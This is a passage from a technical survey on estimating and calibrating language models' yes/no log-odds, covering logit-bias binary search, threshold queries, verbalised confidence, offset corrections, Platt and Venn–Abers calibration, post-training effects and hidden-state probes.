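Some interfaces don't let the observer choose the temperature. According to Anthropic, Claude models from version 4.7 onwards reject any temperature below 1, and the OpenAI-compatible interface lowers any value above 1 to 1. The models also reject any top_p other than 0.99, and each sampled answer requires a separate request.

A top_p of 0.99, like the 0.98 mentioned earlier, can stop the rarer answer from ever appearing. Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.985 and "No" has 0.015. "Yes" alone falls short of 0.99, so both answers remain possible and the counts estimate the correct log-odds of 4.2. If "Yes" has 0.992, it reaches 0.99 alone, and the model will never print "No", however many samples are drawn. With one token for each answer and no reasoning, sampling at this setting therefore can't measure log-odds beyond about 4.6 in either direction.

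If the model has to reason before answering, as GPT-6 Astra does, repeated sampling estimates how often it says yes after reasoning. This is the average described earlier, taken over many pieces of reasoning, and its log-odds can differ greatly from those of an immediate answer. The standard error formula still applies, because every call draws new reasoning and a new answer.

The limit of 4.6 doesn't apply to this average, because different pieces of reasoning can end with different answers even if each one gives its answer a probability above 0.99. But top_p also removes unlikely tokens at every step of the reasoning, so the model may never produce some unusual lines of argument that would have led to the rarer answer.

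### Searching for the point where the answer flips

Where logit bias still works, the observer can measure the log-odds by finding how large a bias it takes to change the answer. To test whether the log-odds is at least t, the observer subtracts t from the logit of "yes" and uses greedy decoding. The model then prints "yes" if

(logit of "yes" − t) ≥ logit of "no"

which is the same as log-odds ≥ t. Each call gives one bit of information. A binary search puts each new threshold in the middle of the remaining range, so every call halves the range. Covering −20 to 20 in steps of 0.1 means telling 400 steps apart, which takes nine calls because 2⁹ is 512.

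If the true log-odds is 6.9, the search first tries thresholds of 0 (yes), 10 (no), 5 (yes), 7.5 (no) and 6.25 (yes). After nine calls, it has narrowed the value to between 6.88 and 6.95. Sampling would need more than 600,000 calls to estimate the same log-odds with a standard error of 0.04.

The observer usually also adds a large bias, such as 50, to both answers so that the model prints nothing else. The shared bias cancels when the two answers are compared. However, it hides cases where the answers have a low total probability, as constrained output can, so the observer should first run the prompts without any bias. The result compares two particular tokens, such as "Yes" and "No", and doesn't include the probabilities of variants such as "yes" and "no".

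If an interface accepts the bias without applying it, as Anthropic's does, every call returns the same answer and the search ends near −20 or 20. A result near either value is a reason to check whether the interface applies the bias.

Small random variations in the logits have little effect on the estimate. They can change a comparison only when the log-odds is close to the threshold, and the search then usually ends near that threshold, so the estimate is still close to the true value.

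A logit bias also helps if the temperature is fixed at 1 and the printed answer is random. Subtracting 7 from the logit of "yes" turns a log-odds of 6.9 into −0.1, so the two answers become about equally common. The observer can then estimate the shifted value from 100 calls with a standard error of 0.2, and add 7 to recover the original log-odds. Without the bias, the formula gives a standard error of 3.2, and most sets of 100 calls would not contain a single "no".

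### One threshold query per question

Calibration is a property of a whole dataset, so measuring it doesn't require the log-odds for every question. In *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, Plaud and colleagues ask for only one bit per question and vary the threshold from question to question.

Their method for the Brier score shows why this works. For a yes/no question, this score is the squared difference between the two-way probability of yes, s, and the correct answer, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The observer draws a threshold t at random between 0 and 1, then uses a biased query to find out whether s is at least t. The observer records:

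- 2(1 − t) if the correct answer is yes and s is below t
- 2t if the correct answer is no and s is at least t
- 0 otherwise

The average of these records estimates the Brier score without bias. For example, if s is 0.8 and the correct answer is yes, the true score is 0.04. A random threshold lies above 0.8 one time in five, and the recorded values then average 0.2, so the overall average is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The random thresholds add noise, with a standard error of at most 0.018 over 1,000 questions.

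Plaud and colleagues tested the approach on Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2, four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used 3,270 yes/no questions from BoolQ and 56,168 true/false questions made from the exam questions in MMLU. The models answered with the labels A and B. Swapping the labels changed the probability of the same answer by an average of 23 percentage points for Mistral and 4 for Gemma, so the researchers randomised which label meant "true".

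The researchers ran 1,000 biased queries on each model, with thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99, to check that logit bias worked as expected. All 4,000 outputs were A or B, and all matched the comparison calculated directly from the logits. The researchers then simulated the queries for the main experiments from stored logits, so their results don't include the noise of a commercial interface.

They compared several ways to estimate the expected calibration error. The figures below are the typical errors of those estimates relative to the value from full probabilities, averaged over the eight combinations of model and dataset:

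| Method | 1 call per question | 4 calls | 8 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random threshold | 0.018 | | |
| Verbalised probability | 0.173 | | |
| Repeated sampling | 0.188 | 0.044 | 0.018 |
| Binary search | 0.161 | 0.010 | About 0.001 |

One threshold query per question was about as accurate as eight samples. It was the best single-call method in six of the eight combinations. Both exceptions involved Qwen2.5, whose probabilities were mostly so close to 0 or 1 that even one sample was a good approximation.

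The same bits can be used to correct a model's overconfidence. Temperature scaling divides every log-odds by one number, which the researcher chooses so that the probabilities fit a set of questions with known answers. Plaud and colleagues chose this number using one bit from each of 1,024 questions. On new questions, the correction achieved over 98% of the improvement that full probabilities would have given, while binary search needed five or six calls per question to match it. An observer can apply the correction by changing the temperature setting, if the interface allows it.

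### Asking the model for a probability

The simplest substitute is a verbalised probability. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) prompts for "an integer between 0 and 100" based on how likely the answer is to be correct. The idea dates back at least to *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), which trained a model to add lines such as "Confidence: 59%" after answers to arithmetic questions.

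The number usually refers to the answer the model has just given. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, therefore convert a confidence c into a probability of yes:

P(yes) = c if the answer is yes, and 1 − c if the answer is no

A "no" with 95% confidence becomes a 0.05 probability of "yes", or −2.9 on the log-odds scale. Without this conversion, a confident "no" would get the same score as an equally confident "yes". *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* (Wang, Szarvas and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar conversion to approximate logits for recalibrating the stated probabilities. The converted number is on the same scale as a token log-odds, but isn't necessarily an estimate of it.

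Stated probabilities take few distinct values. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that most fall between 80% and 100% and most are multiples of 5. On the log-odds scale, 80%, 85%, 90% and 95% become 1.4, 1.7, 2.2 and 2.9, and 100% becomes infinite. Sun and colleagues tested 25 combinations of nine models and three datasets of two-way questions. The median combination had six distinct confidence levels, and the most common level typically covered 58% of cases.

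The way a model writes a number helps to explain this. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *ConfTuner* that a stated percentage is a choice among number tokens from 0 to 100. Under greedy decoding, the model prints the most probable token. If that is 95 for many questions, they all get the same score, even if the probabilities of 94 and 96 vary. Models probably favour round numbers because people write them more often.

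Asking for more digits doesn't help. When Sun and colleagues asked for three decimals, the ranking got worse in all six combinations they tried. A coarser scale may work better, since *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that a scale from 0 to 20 outperformed the usual 0 to 100. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) gets finer values by averaging the possible digits, weighted by their probabilities, but that requires log-probabilities, which the observer lacks.

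### Stated confidence against token probabilities

Studies that compare token probabilities with stated confidence usually test how well each predicts whether the model's answer is correct. In Grimbly's study, token probabilities were better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUC of 0.82 against 0.71 in English and 0.60 against 0.54 in the African languages. The two scores were about equally well calibrated in English, but token probabilities were better calibrated in the African languages, with an expected calibration error of 0.43 against 0.56.

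On two-way questions, a stated score can rank cases nearly as well as a token score. Only two of the models that Sun and colleagues tested returned log-probabilities, and for these the token score ranked cases slightly better than the stated score. The token score also gave more distinct values, though 65% to 94% of cases had a token-based confidence above 0.99.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, showed that the winner can depend on the prompt used to read the token probabilities. They had five open models answer open-ended and exam questions from four datasets and state their confidence. They then kept the answers fixed and calculated their token probabilities after different prompts. These are averages over the 20 combinations of model and dataset:

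| Score | AUC | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.76 | 0.31 |

Stated confidence ranked answers better than the first token score and worse than the second. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the prompt also changed which score was better calibrated. A claim that one kind of confidence is better therefore needs to specify the prompt used to obtain the token probabilities. Grimbly cites a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues that found stated confidence better calibrated than token probabilities for closed models trained on human feedback.

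Many of today's leading models return no log-probabilities, so nobody outside the companies that make them can make this comparison. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 leading models on 200 questions. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated. Two models had better Brier scores than the human tester, but several did worse than a baseline that guessed at random with calibrated confidence.

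### Why a stated probability is a different quantity

A model asked whether a fair coin will land heads might answer "no" with a token probability of 0.99, then correctly state that its answer has a 50% chance of being right. The token log-odds is −4.6, while the stated probability converts to log-odds of 0. Both are correct because the first measures how strongly the model favours an answer, while the second describes the coin.

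The two numbers also come from different steps, because the model writes the stated probability only after it has processed its answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) blocked connections between positions in Gemma 3 27B and other models to see where stated confidence comes from. Information about confidence passed from the answer tokens to the position just after the answer, and from there to the stated confidence. The internal states at that position explained much of the variation in stated confidence that the answer's log-probabilities did not explain.

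Training can improve the calibration of a model's stated confidence without using token log-odds as a target. Li and colleagues trained three models by rewarding number tokens that matched whether the answer was right. The average calibration error of the stated confidence fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for Llama, from 0.38 to 0.29 for Qwen and from 0.44 to 0.19 for Ministral.

A model can also work out a probability in writing before stating it. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave models starting probabilities for eight invented protein classes, experimental results, and the formulas needed to update the probabilities. The models' stated probabilities were far from correct without reasoning but nearly exact with it. When a model calculates a probability this way, the result may be much more useful than the log-odds of an immediate answer.

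But stated probabilities for related questions may be inconsistent, especially when each question is asked in a separate chat. Filbry and colleagues asked three models about future events and checked whether the answers followed basic rules, such as that an event can't be more likely than a broader event that includes it. When they asked each question in a separate chat, the answers broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the related questions in one chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to 1 scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

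Log-odds estimated from a stated confidence may even differ in sign from those computed from token probabilities, because asking for a confidence can change the answer. On Grimbly's multiple-choice questions in African languages, the prompt that asked for a confidence and the one used for token probabilities led to the same choice only 73% of the time.

### What each substitute recovers

The table assumes that the observer wants the log-odds of an immediate answer, without reasoning.

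| Substitute | Calls per question | Sign | Ranking | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Tens to thousands | Yes, unless it is close to zero | Roughly, with ties among unanimous questions | Only while both answers appear |
| Binary search with logit bias | About 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes, up to noise and the range searched |
| One random threshold | 1 | No | No | No, but it measures calibration across a dataset |
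| Verbalised probability | 1 | Usually | Partly, with many ties | No |

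## The threshold: bias towards one answer and how to correct it

The usual threshold for turning a log-odds into an answer is zero. It failed in the capital-cities example because the model leaned towards "yes" on every question, even when the correct answer was "no".

### Evidence plus an offset

A simple description of such a lean splits the log-odds into two parts:

log-odds of an item = evidence about the item + offset

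An item's log-odds are the sum of the evidence, which varies from item to item, and an offset, which is the same for every item that shares a prompt. The offset comes from the wording, the answer labels and the model's general tendencies. We can measure only the sum, so separating the two parts requires a convention. With equal numbers of true and false items, we can define the evidence to average zero, and the offset is then the average log-odds.

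Suppose a model gives these log-odds to ten items:

| Items | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| Five true | 5.8, 5.2, 4.9, 4.3, 3.6 |
| Five false | 3.8, 3.3, 2.9, 2.5, 2.1 |

With the threshold at 0, every answer is "yes" and accuracy is 50%. Raising the threshold to 4 leaves one error, the true item with log-odds of 3.6, so accuracy is 90%. The AUC is 0.96 in both cases because 24 of the 25 true-false pairs are in the right order, and adding the same offset to every score doesn't change the order.

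Villuri and colleagues tested this description by varying the wording, labels and option order for five small models. Across the 90 combinations with meaningful labels, accuracy fell as the offset grew relative to the spread of the log-odds (rank correlation −0.93). Accuracy was at chance when the offset exceeded about two standard deviations. The AUC varied much less between prompts than accuracy did.

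Some offset can be correct. By Bayes' rule, a rational judge's log-odds are the log-odds before seeing the item plus the evidence from the item. If 80% of the items are true, the correct offset is log(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.4, and only the difference from that value is bias.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists make the same split in signal detection theory, which separates how well a judge tells two kinds of case apart (sensitivity, d′) from how readily the judge says yes (the criterion, c). Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

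d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

H is the share of true items the model answers yes to, and F is the share of false items it answers yes to. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A positive c means the model leans towards no.

In the ten-item example, H and F are both 1 at a threshold of 0, and z(1) is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to each count of yes answers and 1 to each total. This gives a d′ of 0 and a c of −1.4, so the answers show no sensitivity and a strong bias towards yes. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) instead calculates sensitivity from the log-odds, as d′ = √2 × z(AUC), which gives a high value of 2.5 for the same ten items.

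Laubrock also tested whether the offset can change while sensitivity stays the same. Six pretrained models and their post-trained versions classified German texts as human-written or AI-written, after a sentence stating that 20% or 80% of the texts were AI-written. Raising the stated share moved the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both shares. Sensitivity changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. A constant offset is therefore a good but inexact approximation.

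An offset can't explain an AUC below 0.5, and moving the threshold can't correct it, because neither changes how the texts are ranked. On newspaper texts, the post-trained Qwen3-8B had a d′ of −1.01, so it tended to give human texts a higher log-odds for "AI" than it gave AI texts.

### Where the offset comes from

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) summarises two 2021 papers that identified several causes of this bias. Zhao and colleagues found that models favour answers that are common words. If "yes" followed questions three times as often as "no" in the training text, a model with no evidence would start from a log-odds of log 3, or 1.1.

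Zhao and colleagues also found that worked examples in the prompt bias the answer towards their most common label and towards the label of the last example. The order of the options can also bias the answer. In Laubrock's study, the pretrained OLMo 2 classified 89% of short chat messages as AI-written with the options in one order and 0% with them in the other.

Holtzman and colleagues described competition between surface forms, in which several ways of giving the same answer share its probability. Suppose a model puts 0.3 on "Yes", 0.3 on "Correct" and 0.4 on "No". The log-odds of "Yes" against "No" is −0.29, although the two affirmative answers together would give 0.41. Pooling spellings of "yes" doesn't help, because "Correct" is a different word. If "Yes" gets half of the affirmative probability on every item, every log-odds is too low by log 2, or 0.69.

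*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested another possible cause, a tendency to agree with whatever the question proposes, and found that models didn't show it. In English, they leaned towards "no" whether it meant agreement or disagreement, and there was no clear pattern in German or Polish. Models might have been expected to agree because people tend to do so in surveys, and models are trained on human text and human approval.

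A bias towards "no" can be a bias towards the word itself or towards what it means. Dong and colleagues asked open models whether using a tool was wise in a given situation, such as using a humidifier in a very dry room. They used a rule to score the evidence for each action from −3 to 3, and yes was correct when the score was above zero. Of the 21 models whose criterion they could measure well with reasoning off, 18 answered yes less often than the rule warranted. Dong and colleagues then reversed the question ("Is using the tool a mistake?"). A bias against acting should now produce more yes answers, while a bias towards the word "No" should still produce more no answers. Of 16 models tested, four were mainly biased towards the word, and the other twelve were still biased against acting after the researchers had allowed for the word bias.

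### Yes-bias and no-bias in current models

Hasan and colleagues gave 29 models questions about simple inferences, such as whether "Savir must be at the party" makes it probable that he will be there. They asked each question in a plain form and a negated one ("Is it false that...?"). Over all questions, 15 models were more accurate when the answer was yes and 14 when it was no. These are six of them, with criteria calculated from the published accuracies:

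| Model | Plain questions: accuracy when yes is correct | Plain questions: accuracy when no is correct | Criterion, plain | Criterion, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89% | 87% | −0.06 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 65% | −1.07 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67% | 89% | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98% | 98% | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-14B | 47% | 73% | 0.34 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 99.7% | 3% | −2.31 | −1.08 |

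Opus 4.7 and Gemma 4 31B have almost no bias on plain questions but lean clearly towards no on negated ones. Sonnet 4.6 leans strongly towards yes on plain questions and slightly towards no on negated ones. Calling a model "yes-biased" is therefore informative only if the question wording is specified. Model size doesn't predict the direction of the bias either. Within the Qwen3 family, the overall lean is towards yes at 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters and towards no at 4, 14 and 32 billion.

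These figures come from printed answers, so they show the direction of the offset but not its size in log-odds. The questions also cover only one narrow kind of reasoning.

### Corrections without labelled cases

The simplest corrections estimate the offset and subtract it. They differ in where the estimate comes from:

| Method | Corrected log-odds | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Content-free input | L(item) − L("N/A") | One extra call per prompt |
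| Median centring | L(item) − median of all L | A batch of items and the share that are true |
| Negated question | ½ × (L(question) − L(negated question)) | One extra call per item |

The **content-free input** method, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2021, replaces the item with a placeholder such as "N/A" and keeps the rest of the prompt. The placeholder contains no evidence, so any remaining log-odds should be the offset. This assumes that the model treats a placeholder like a real item. The assumption failed for the logic questions put to Qwen3-0.6B. The correction raised accuracy only from 50% to 55.9%, and different placeholders gave offsets that varied by two standard deviations. Later refinements, which Hasan and colleagues trace to Fei and colleagues (2023) and Zhou and colleagues (2024), estimate the offset from words from the task or from the average prediction over a batch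 of real items.

**Median centring** puts the threshold at the median score when half the items are true, because half the answers should then be yes. If 30% are true, the threshold goes at the value that only 30% of the scores exceed. On the same logic questions, this method gave 81.0% accuracy, the same as a threshold fitted to labelled cases.

The method needs the right base rate. If 90% of a batch is true and the observer assumes 50%, half the answers will be no, and accuracy can't exceed 60% even with a perfect ranking. When the base rate is exactly right, errors come in pairs, with one wrong yes for each wrong no. In the ten-item example, setting the threshold at the median of 3.7 wrongly rejects the true item at 3.6 and wrongly accepts the false one at 3.8, so accuracy is 80% instead of 90%.

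**Negated question.** If negation reverses the evidence and leaves the offset alone, then

L(question) = evidence + offset

L(negated question) = −evidence + offset

Half the difference between the two log-odds is the evidence, and half their sum is the offset. For example, log-odds of 5.8 and 2.0 give evidence of 1.9 and an offset of 3.9. The first weakness of this method, shown in the table of criteria, is that negation often changes the offset, and half of that change stays in the corrected score.

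It is worse if the model misses the negation, because the evidence then has the same sign in both lines and cancels. Qwen3-0.6B scored 38% on the negated version of the logic questions, and 32 of its 40 "no" answers were to questions about faulty conclusions, where the correct answer was now "yes". Large models also fail if the negation is ambiguous. When Hasan and colleagues replaced "incorrect" or "invalid" with "not correct" or "not valid", Sonnet 4.6's share of "yes" answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%, and its accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%. In ordinary English, "Is it not correct that...?" can be a request for agreement, so "Is it false that...?" is safer.

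### Corrections fitted to labelled cases

An observer who knows the answers to some items can choose the threshold that gives the highest accuracy on them, then test it on other items. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a paper on long-term memory in AI agents, used a Qwen model to judge which records to let through. With the threshold at zero, the model wrongly admitted 96–99% of natural records. The paper instead set the threshold using all conversations but one, allowing at most 10% false positives, and evaluated it on the conversation left out.

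A threshold fitted to only a few labels is uncertain. In the ten-item example, any threshold from 3.3 to 3.6 or from 3.8 to 4.3 gives 90% accuracy. A fitted threshold may also fail on a new prompt. Villuri and colleagues found that their threshold worked on new logical structures but only partly on new wordings, where accuracy dropped to between 63% and 75% if the offsets were far apart. Some models give almost only extreme scores, which is why *Memory Is a Derivation* left Gemma and Llama at their default threshold.

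**Platt scaling** fits two numbers, a and b, and converts the log-odds L into a probability:

P(yes is correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × L + b)))

The calibrated log-odds is a × L + b. The intercept b corrects the offset, and the slope a shrinks or stretches the scale. The answer flips at the threshold L = −b / a. Temperature scaling is the special case with b = 0, so it can reduce overconfidence but cannot move the threshold away from zero.

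On the logic questions, Platt scaling was no more accurate than a single fitted threshold, which is expected because accuracy depends only on the score at which the answer flips. Its advantage is that it produces probabilities. It needs enough labelled cases to fit the slope, and it assumes an S-shaped relationship between score and truth. Fitted to the ten items above, it has a slope of about 4.5 and an intercept of about −17. The top score of 5.8 then becomes a probability of 99.99%, which is more certainty than ten cases can justify.

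**Venn–Abers prediction** drops the assumption about shape and requires only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It works in four steps:

1. Score a set of labelled cases.
2. Add the new item to the set as if its answer were no, fit the best non-decreasing step function, and read off the new item's probability, p₀.
3. Do the same as if its answer were yes, which gives p₁.
4. Combine the two as p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁).

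Suppose the ten items are the labelled cases and a new item scores 4.0. If the new item is labelled no, it joins the true item at 3.6 and the false one at 3.8 in a single step. One of those three cases is true, so p₀ is 0.33. If it is labelled yes, it joins the true items above it, so p₁ is 1. The combined probability is 0.60. The wide gap between 0.33 and 1 is a warning that ten cases give little information about a score of 4.0, and neither Platt scaling nor temperature scaling provides such a warning.

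Giovannotti and Gammerman applied the method to the yes/no questions in BoolQ, using Llama 2 7B. They used 20% of the 12,697 questions for calibration and tested on the rest. The calibration error was low for both pairs of answer tokens they tried, except at very low temperatures. Temperature scaling worked only near particular temperatures, which differed between token pairs. The AUC hardly changed.

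The guarantee behind Venn–Abers prediction holds if the labelled and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. It fails if the new questions come from a different source or use a different prompt. The method also needs more labels than a single threshold, and Giovannotti and Gammerman acknowledge that their calibration set may be too large for some uses.

### Calibrated to the world or faithful to the model

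Calibration makes the log-odds a better forecast of the correct answer, but it can hide how strongly the model favours yes.

In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek to flip a coin, sometimes specifying that it was fair. Each model answered "heads" ten times out of ten, with an average probability of at least 0.998. A scale fitted to real coin flips would convert that probability to 0.50, the right forecast for a coin, but it would hide the fact that these models almost never answer "tails".

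The fitted numbers also depend on the calibration items. If 90% of them are true instead of 50%, the intercept rises by log 9, or 2.2, even though the model is the same. If the score has an AUC of 0.5, calibration assigns every item the base rate as its probability, whichever answer the model prefers.

Platt scaling can even reverse the model's preference. When Villuri and colleagues replaced yes and no with the arbitrary labels "B" and "A", one model's log-odds had an AUC of 0.03, so its ranking was almost exactly reversed. Subtracting an offset would not change that ranking. A negative slope would raise the AUC to 0.97, but each score would then indicate the opposite of the answer the model favours. To describe the model itself, a researcher should therefore report the raw log-odds along with any fitted slope and intercept.

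### What post-training does to calibration

A model first learns to predict text (pretraining). Developers then train it to follow instructions and to produce answers that people or automatic graders prefer (post-training). Researchers usually cite OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report for the view that pretraining gives good calibration and post-training damages it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI for the finding that calibration gets worse even when accuracy improves.

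Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* why pretraining should help. Pretraining penalises the model by the negative logprob of the correct token. Suppose yes is correct for 60% of a group of questions and the model gives yes a probability of 0.7 on each. The average penalty is 0.696, and lowering the probability to 0.6 would cut it to 0.673. Training tends to remove errors that are this easy to correct.

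Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, has a different optimum. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a model says yes with probability s, its average reward on the same questions is 0.6s + 0.4(1 − s). This is highest at s = 1, so training pushes the log-odds up without limit, even though the evidence is only 60 to 40. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) makes a similar argument about the algorithms in common use and extends it to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

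Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the change in newer models. These are the expected calibration errors on four-option exam questions:

| Model | Pretrained | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
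| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Accuracy rose in all six. Post-training caused most of the damage, and the chat template added a little more. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports a larger relative change on 22,267 factual queries, from 0.017 to 0.264 for Mistral-Nemo-12B.

The problem also appears on yes/no questions. In Xie and colleagues' test on BoolQ, Qwen3-4B was wrong on 15.6% of questions and had a calibration error of 0.149, close to the 0.156 it would have had if it had been completely certain of every answer. GLM-4 9B was wrong on 11.7% of questions but had a calibration error of only 0.037, so the size of the problem varies widely between post-trained models.

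Calibration depends on the kind of post-training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B and found that supervised fine-tuning, which imitates example answers, left calibration much better than DPO did. Xie and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to repair the calibration of Qwen3-4B after its reinforcement learning. The average calibration error over seven tasks fell from 0.163 to 0.034, and the AUC for telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones rose from 0.806 to 0.879. For models that reason before answering, *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) finds that the training method also changes which stage of the reasoning gives reliable confidence.

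Post-training also increases the scale of the log-odds. In Laubrock's study, log-odds for texts of the same class had a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.53 in pretrained models and 0.61 to 2.89 in post-trained ones. The stated share of AI texts also had a larger effect in the post-trained models. By Bayes' rule, raising it from 20% to 80% should add log 16, or 2.8, to every log-odds. The actual increase was 0.2 to 1.4 in the pretrained models and 3.7 to 10.9 in five of the six post-trained ones.

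A new slope and intercept can correct a stretched scale, but not a changed ranking. Post-training lowered sensitivity to AI authorship by 0.34 on average, but it also corrected several models' judgements of negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Not every offset comes from post-training. The pretrained Qwen3-0.6B answered yes to nearly all the logic questions and had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations, which rose to 4.6 in the post-trained version. The pretrained 4-billion-parameter model had almost no offset and was 91.4% accurate.

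## Log-odds compared with probes of the hidden state

Moving the threshold recovers any ranking that the log-odds contains, but not information that the model computed in its hidden states and lost before the last step. To measure this loss, researchers train linear probes on the hidden states and check whether the probes rank cases better than the log-odds does. The differences they find range from almost none to very large, partly because they set up the comparison in different ways.

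### What makes the comparison fair

Log-odds and probes should be compared on the same items, with the same labels and measure. Comparing a probe's accuracy with that of the printed answers is unfair because the probe's threshold is set using labelled cases, while the printed answers use a threshold of zero. Comparing AUCs removes this advantage because AUC doesn't depend on a threshold.

The observer also has to read the log-odds from the right tokens at the right position. Guo and colleagues tested the default P(True) score, which is read from the wrong position, and found an AUC of 0.185 for Qwen3-4B's answers to trivia questions. Almost any probe would look good compared with that, but a correctly read score had an average AUC of 0.87 over three models.

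A probe has hundreds or thousands of adjustable weights, so it can learn peculiarities of its training items. New test items don't solve this if they share a template or a set of facts with the training items. It is safer to hold out whole groups for testing, such as every problem with the same logical structure, and to choose which layer to probe without using those groups.

The wording of a statement may contain cues to its label. If false statements in a dataset include "not" more often than true ones, a probe can score well by detecting "not". Researchers check for such cues by training a classifier on the text alone, or by hiding the part of the input that the model needs to work out the answer. They can also replace the model's weights with random ones. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with Llama-3.1-8B. With random weights, four kinds of probe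 reached AUCs of 0.50 to 0.58 on statements about animals, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. The probes therefore depended on something the model had learned, though this could be how plausible a statement sounds rather than whether it is true.

A probe that does well on its own may add little to what an observer can already see. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, tried to predict errors in answers about cybersecurity. Their baseline combined everything available without hidden states, including token scores, agreement between repeated samples, and the text of the prompt and answer. Adding a score from the hidden states raised the AUC by 0.002 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.004 for Llama-3.1-8B when the model had to recall an identifier, and by 0.029 and 0.060 on multiple-choice questions. The largest gain fell to 0.039 when the baseline included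 the full response.

A probe shows that a linear classifier can predict a property from a hidden state, but not that the model uses that property. To test whether it does, researchers change the hidden state along the probe's direction and see whether the answer changes. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, asked models whether a proposed answer was correct and added the probe's direction at a middle layer. The log-odds of "Yes" rose by 2.39 per unit added, in all 14 combinations of model and dataset, while random directions had essentially no effect. The later layers therefore respond to this direction.

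### A controlled test with logic problems

The study by Villuri and colleagues, which supplied the example of the model that always says YES, meets most of these conditions. It uses 30 logical structures, each a proof of 8 to 16 steps, and fills in each one with 20 different topics, which gives 600 lists of premises. For each list, the model judges the true conclusion and a foil, a false conclusion that differs from it by a single edit. It must answer only YES or NO.

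Most of the foils (527) turn a positive statement into a negative one or the reverse. Another 46 replace one entity with another, and 27 exchange two parts of the sentence. For example, a conclusion that an application builds and a module passes its tests becomes a conclusion that the module builds and the application passes. A language model wrote these foils, so the researchers made 503 more with fixed rules.

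They trained each probe on 29 structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every structure. These are the results for three sizes of Qwen3:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free-form | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, forced choice | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, log-odds with one fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the log-odds | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
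| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Gap between the AUCs | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The smallest model's log-odds ranks the conclusions nearly as well as the probe does, so its main problem is the threshold. The average log-odds is 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Moving the threshold to about 2.9, a value fitted on the other structures, raises accuracy from 50% to 81%.

For the two larger models, the gap is about 0.01, and the 95% confidence intervals only just exclude zero. The drop in the 8B model's free-form accuracy has a different cause. Of its 1,200 replies, 113 contained neither YES nor NO. The log-odds avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what the model writes next.

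A small gap can still matter for individual items. The 4B model answered 82 questions wrongly, and the probe got 52 of them (63.4%) right. But the probe's overall accuracy was 95.0%, which implies that it got about 30 questions wrong that the model had answered correctly.

Putting four worked examples in the prompt helped the smallest model in much the same way as moving the threshold did. The average log-odds fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 81.9%. The AUC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. Letting the model reason for up to 2,048 tokens raised accuracy to 90.2%. No threshold on the immediate log-odds could reach that accuracy, so reasoning probably added new computation.

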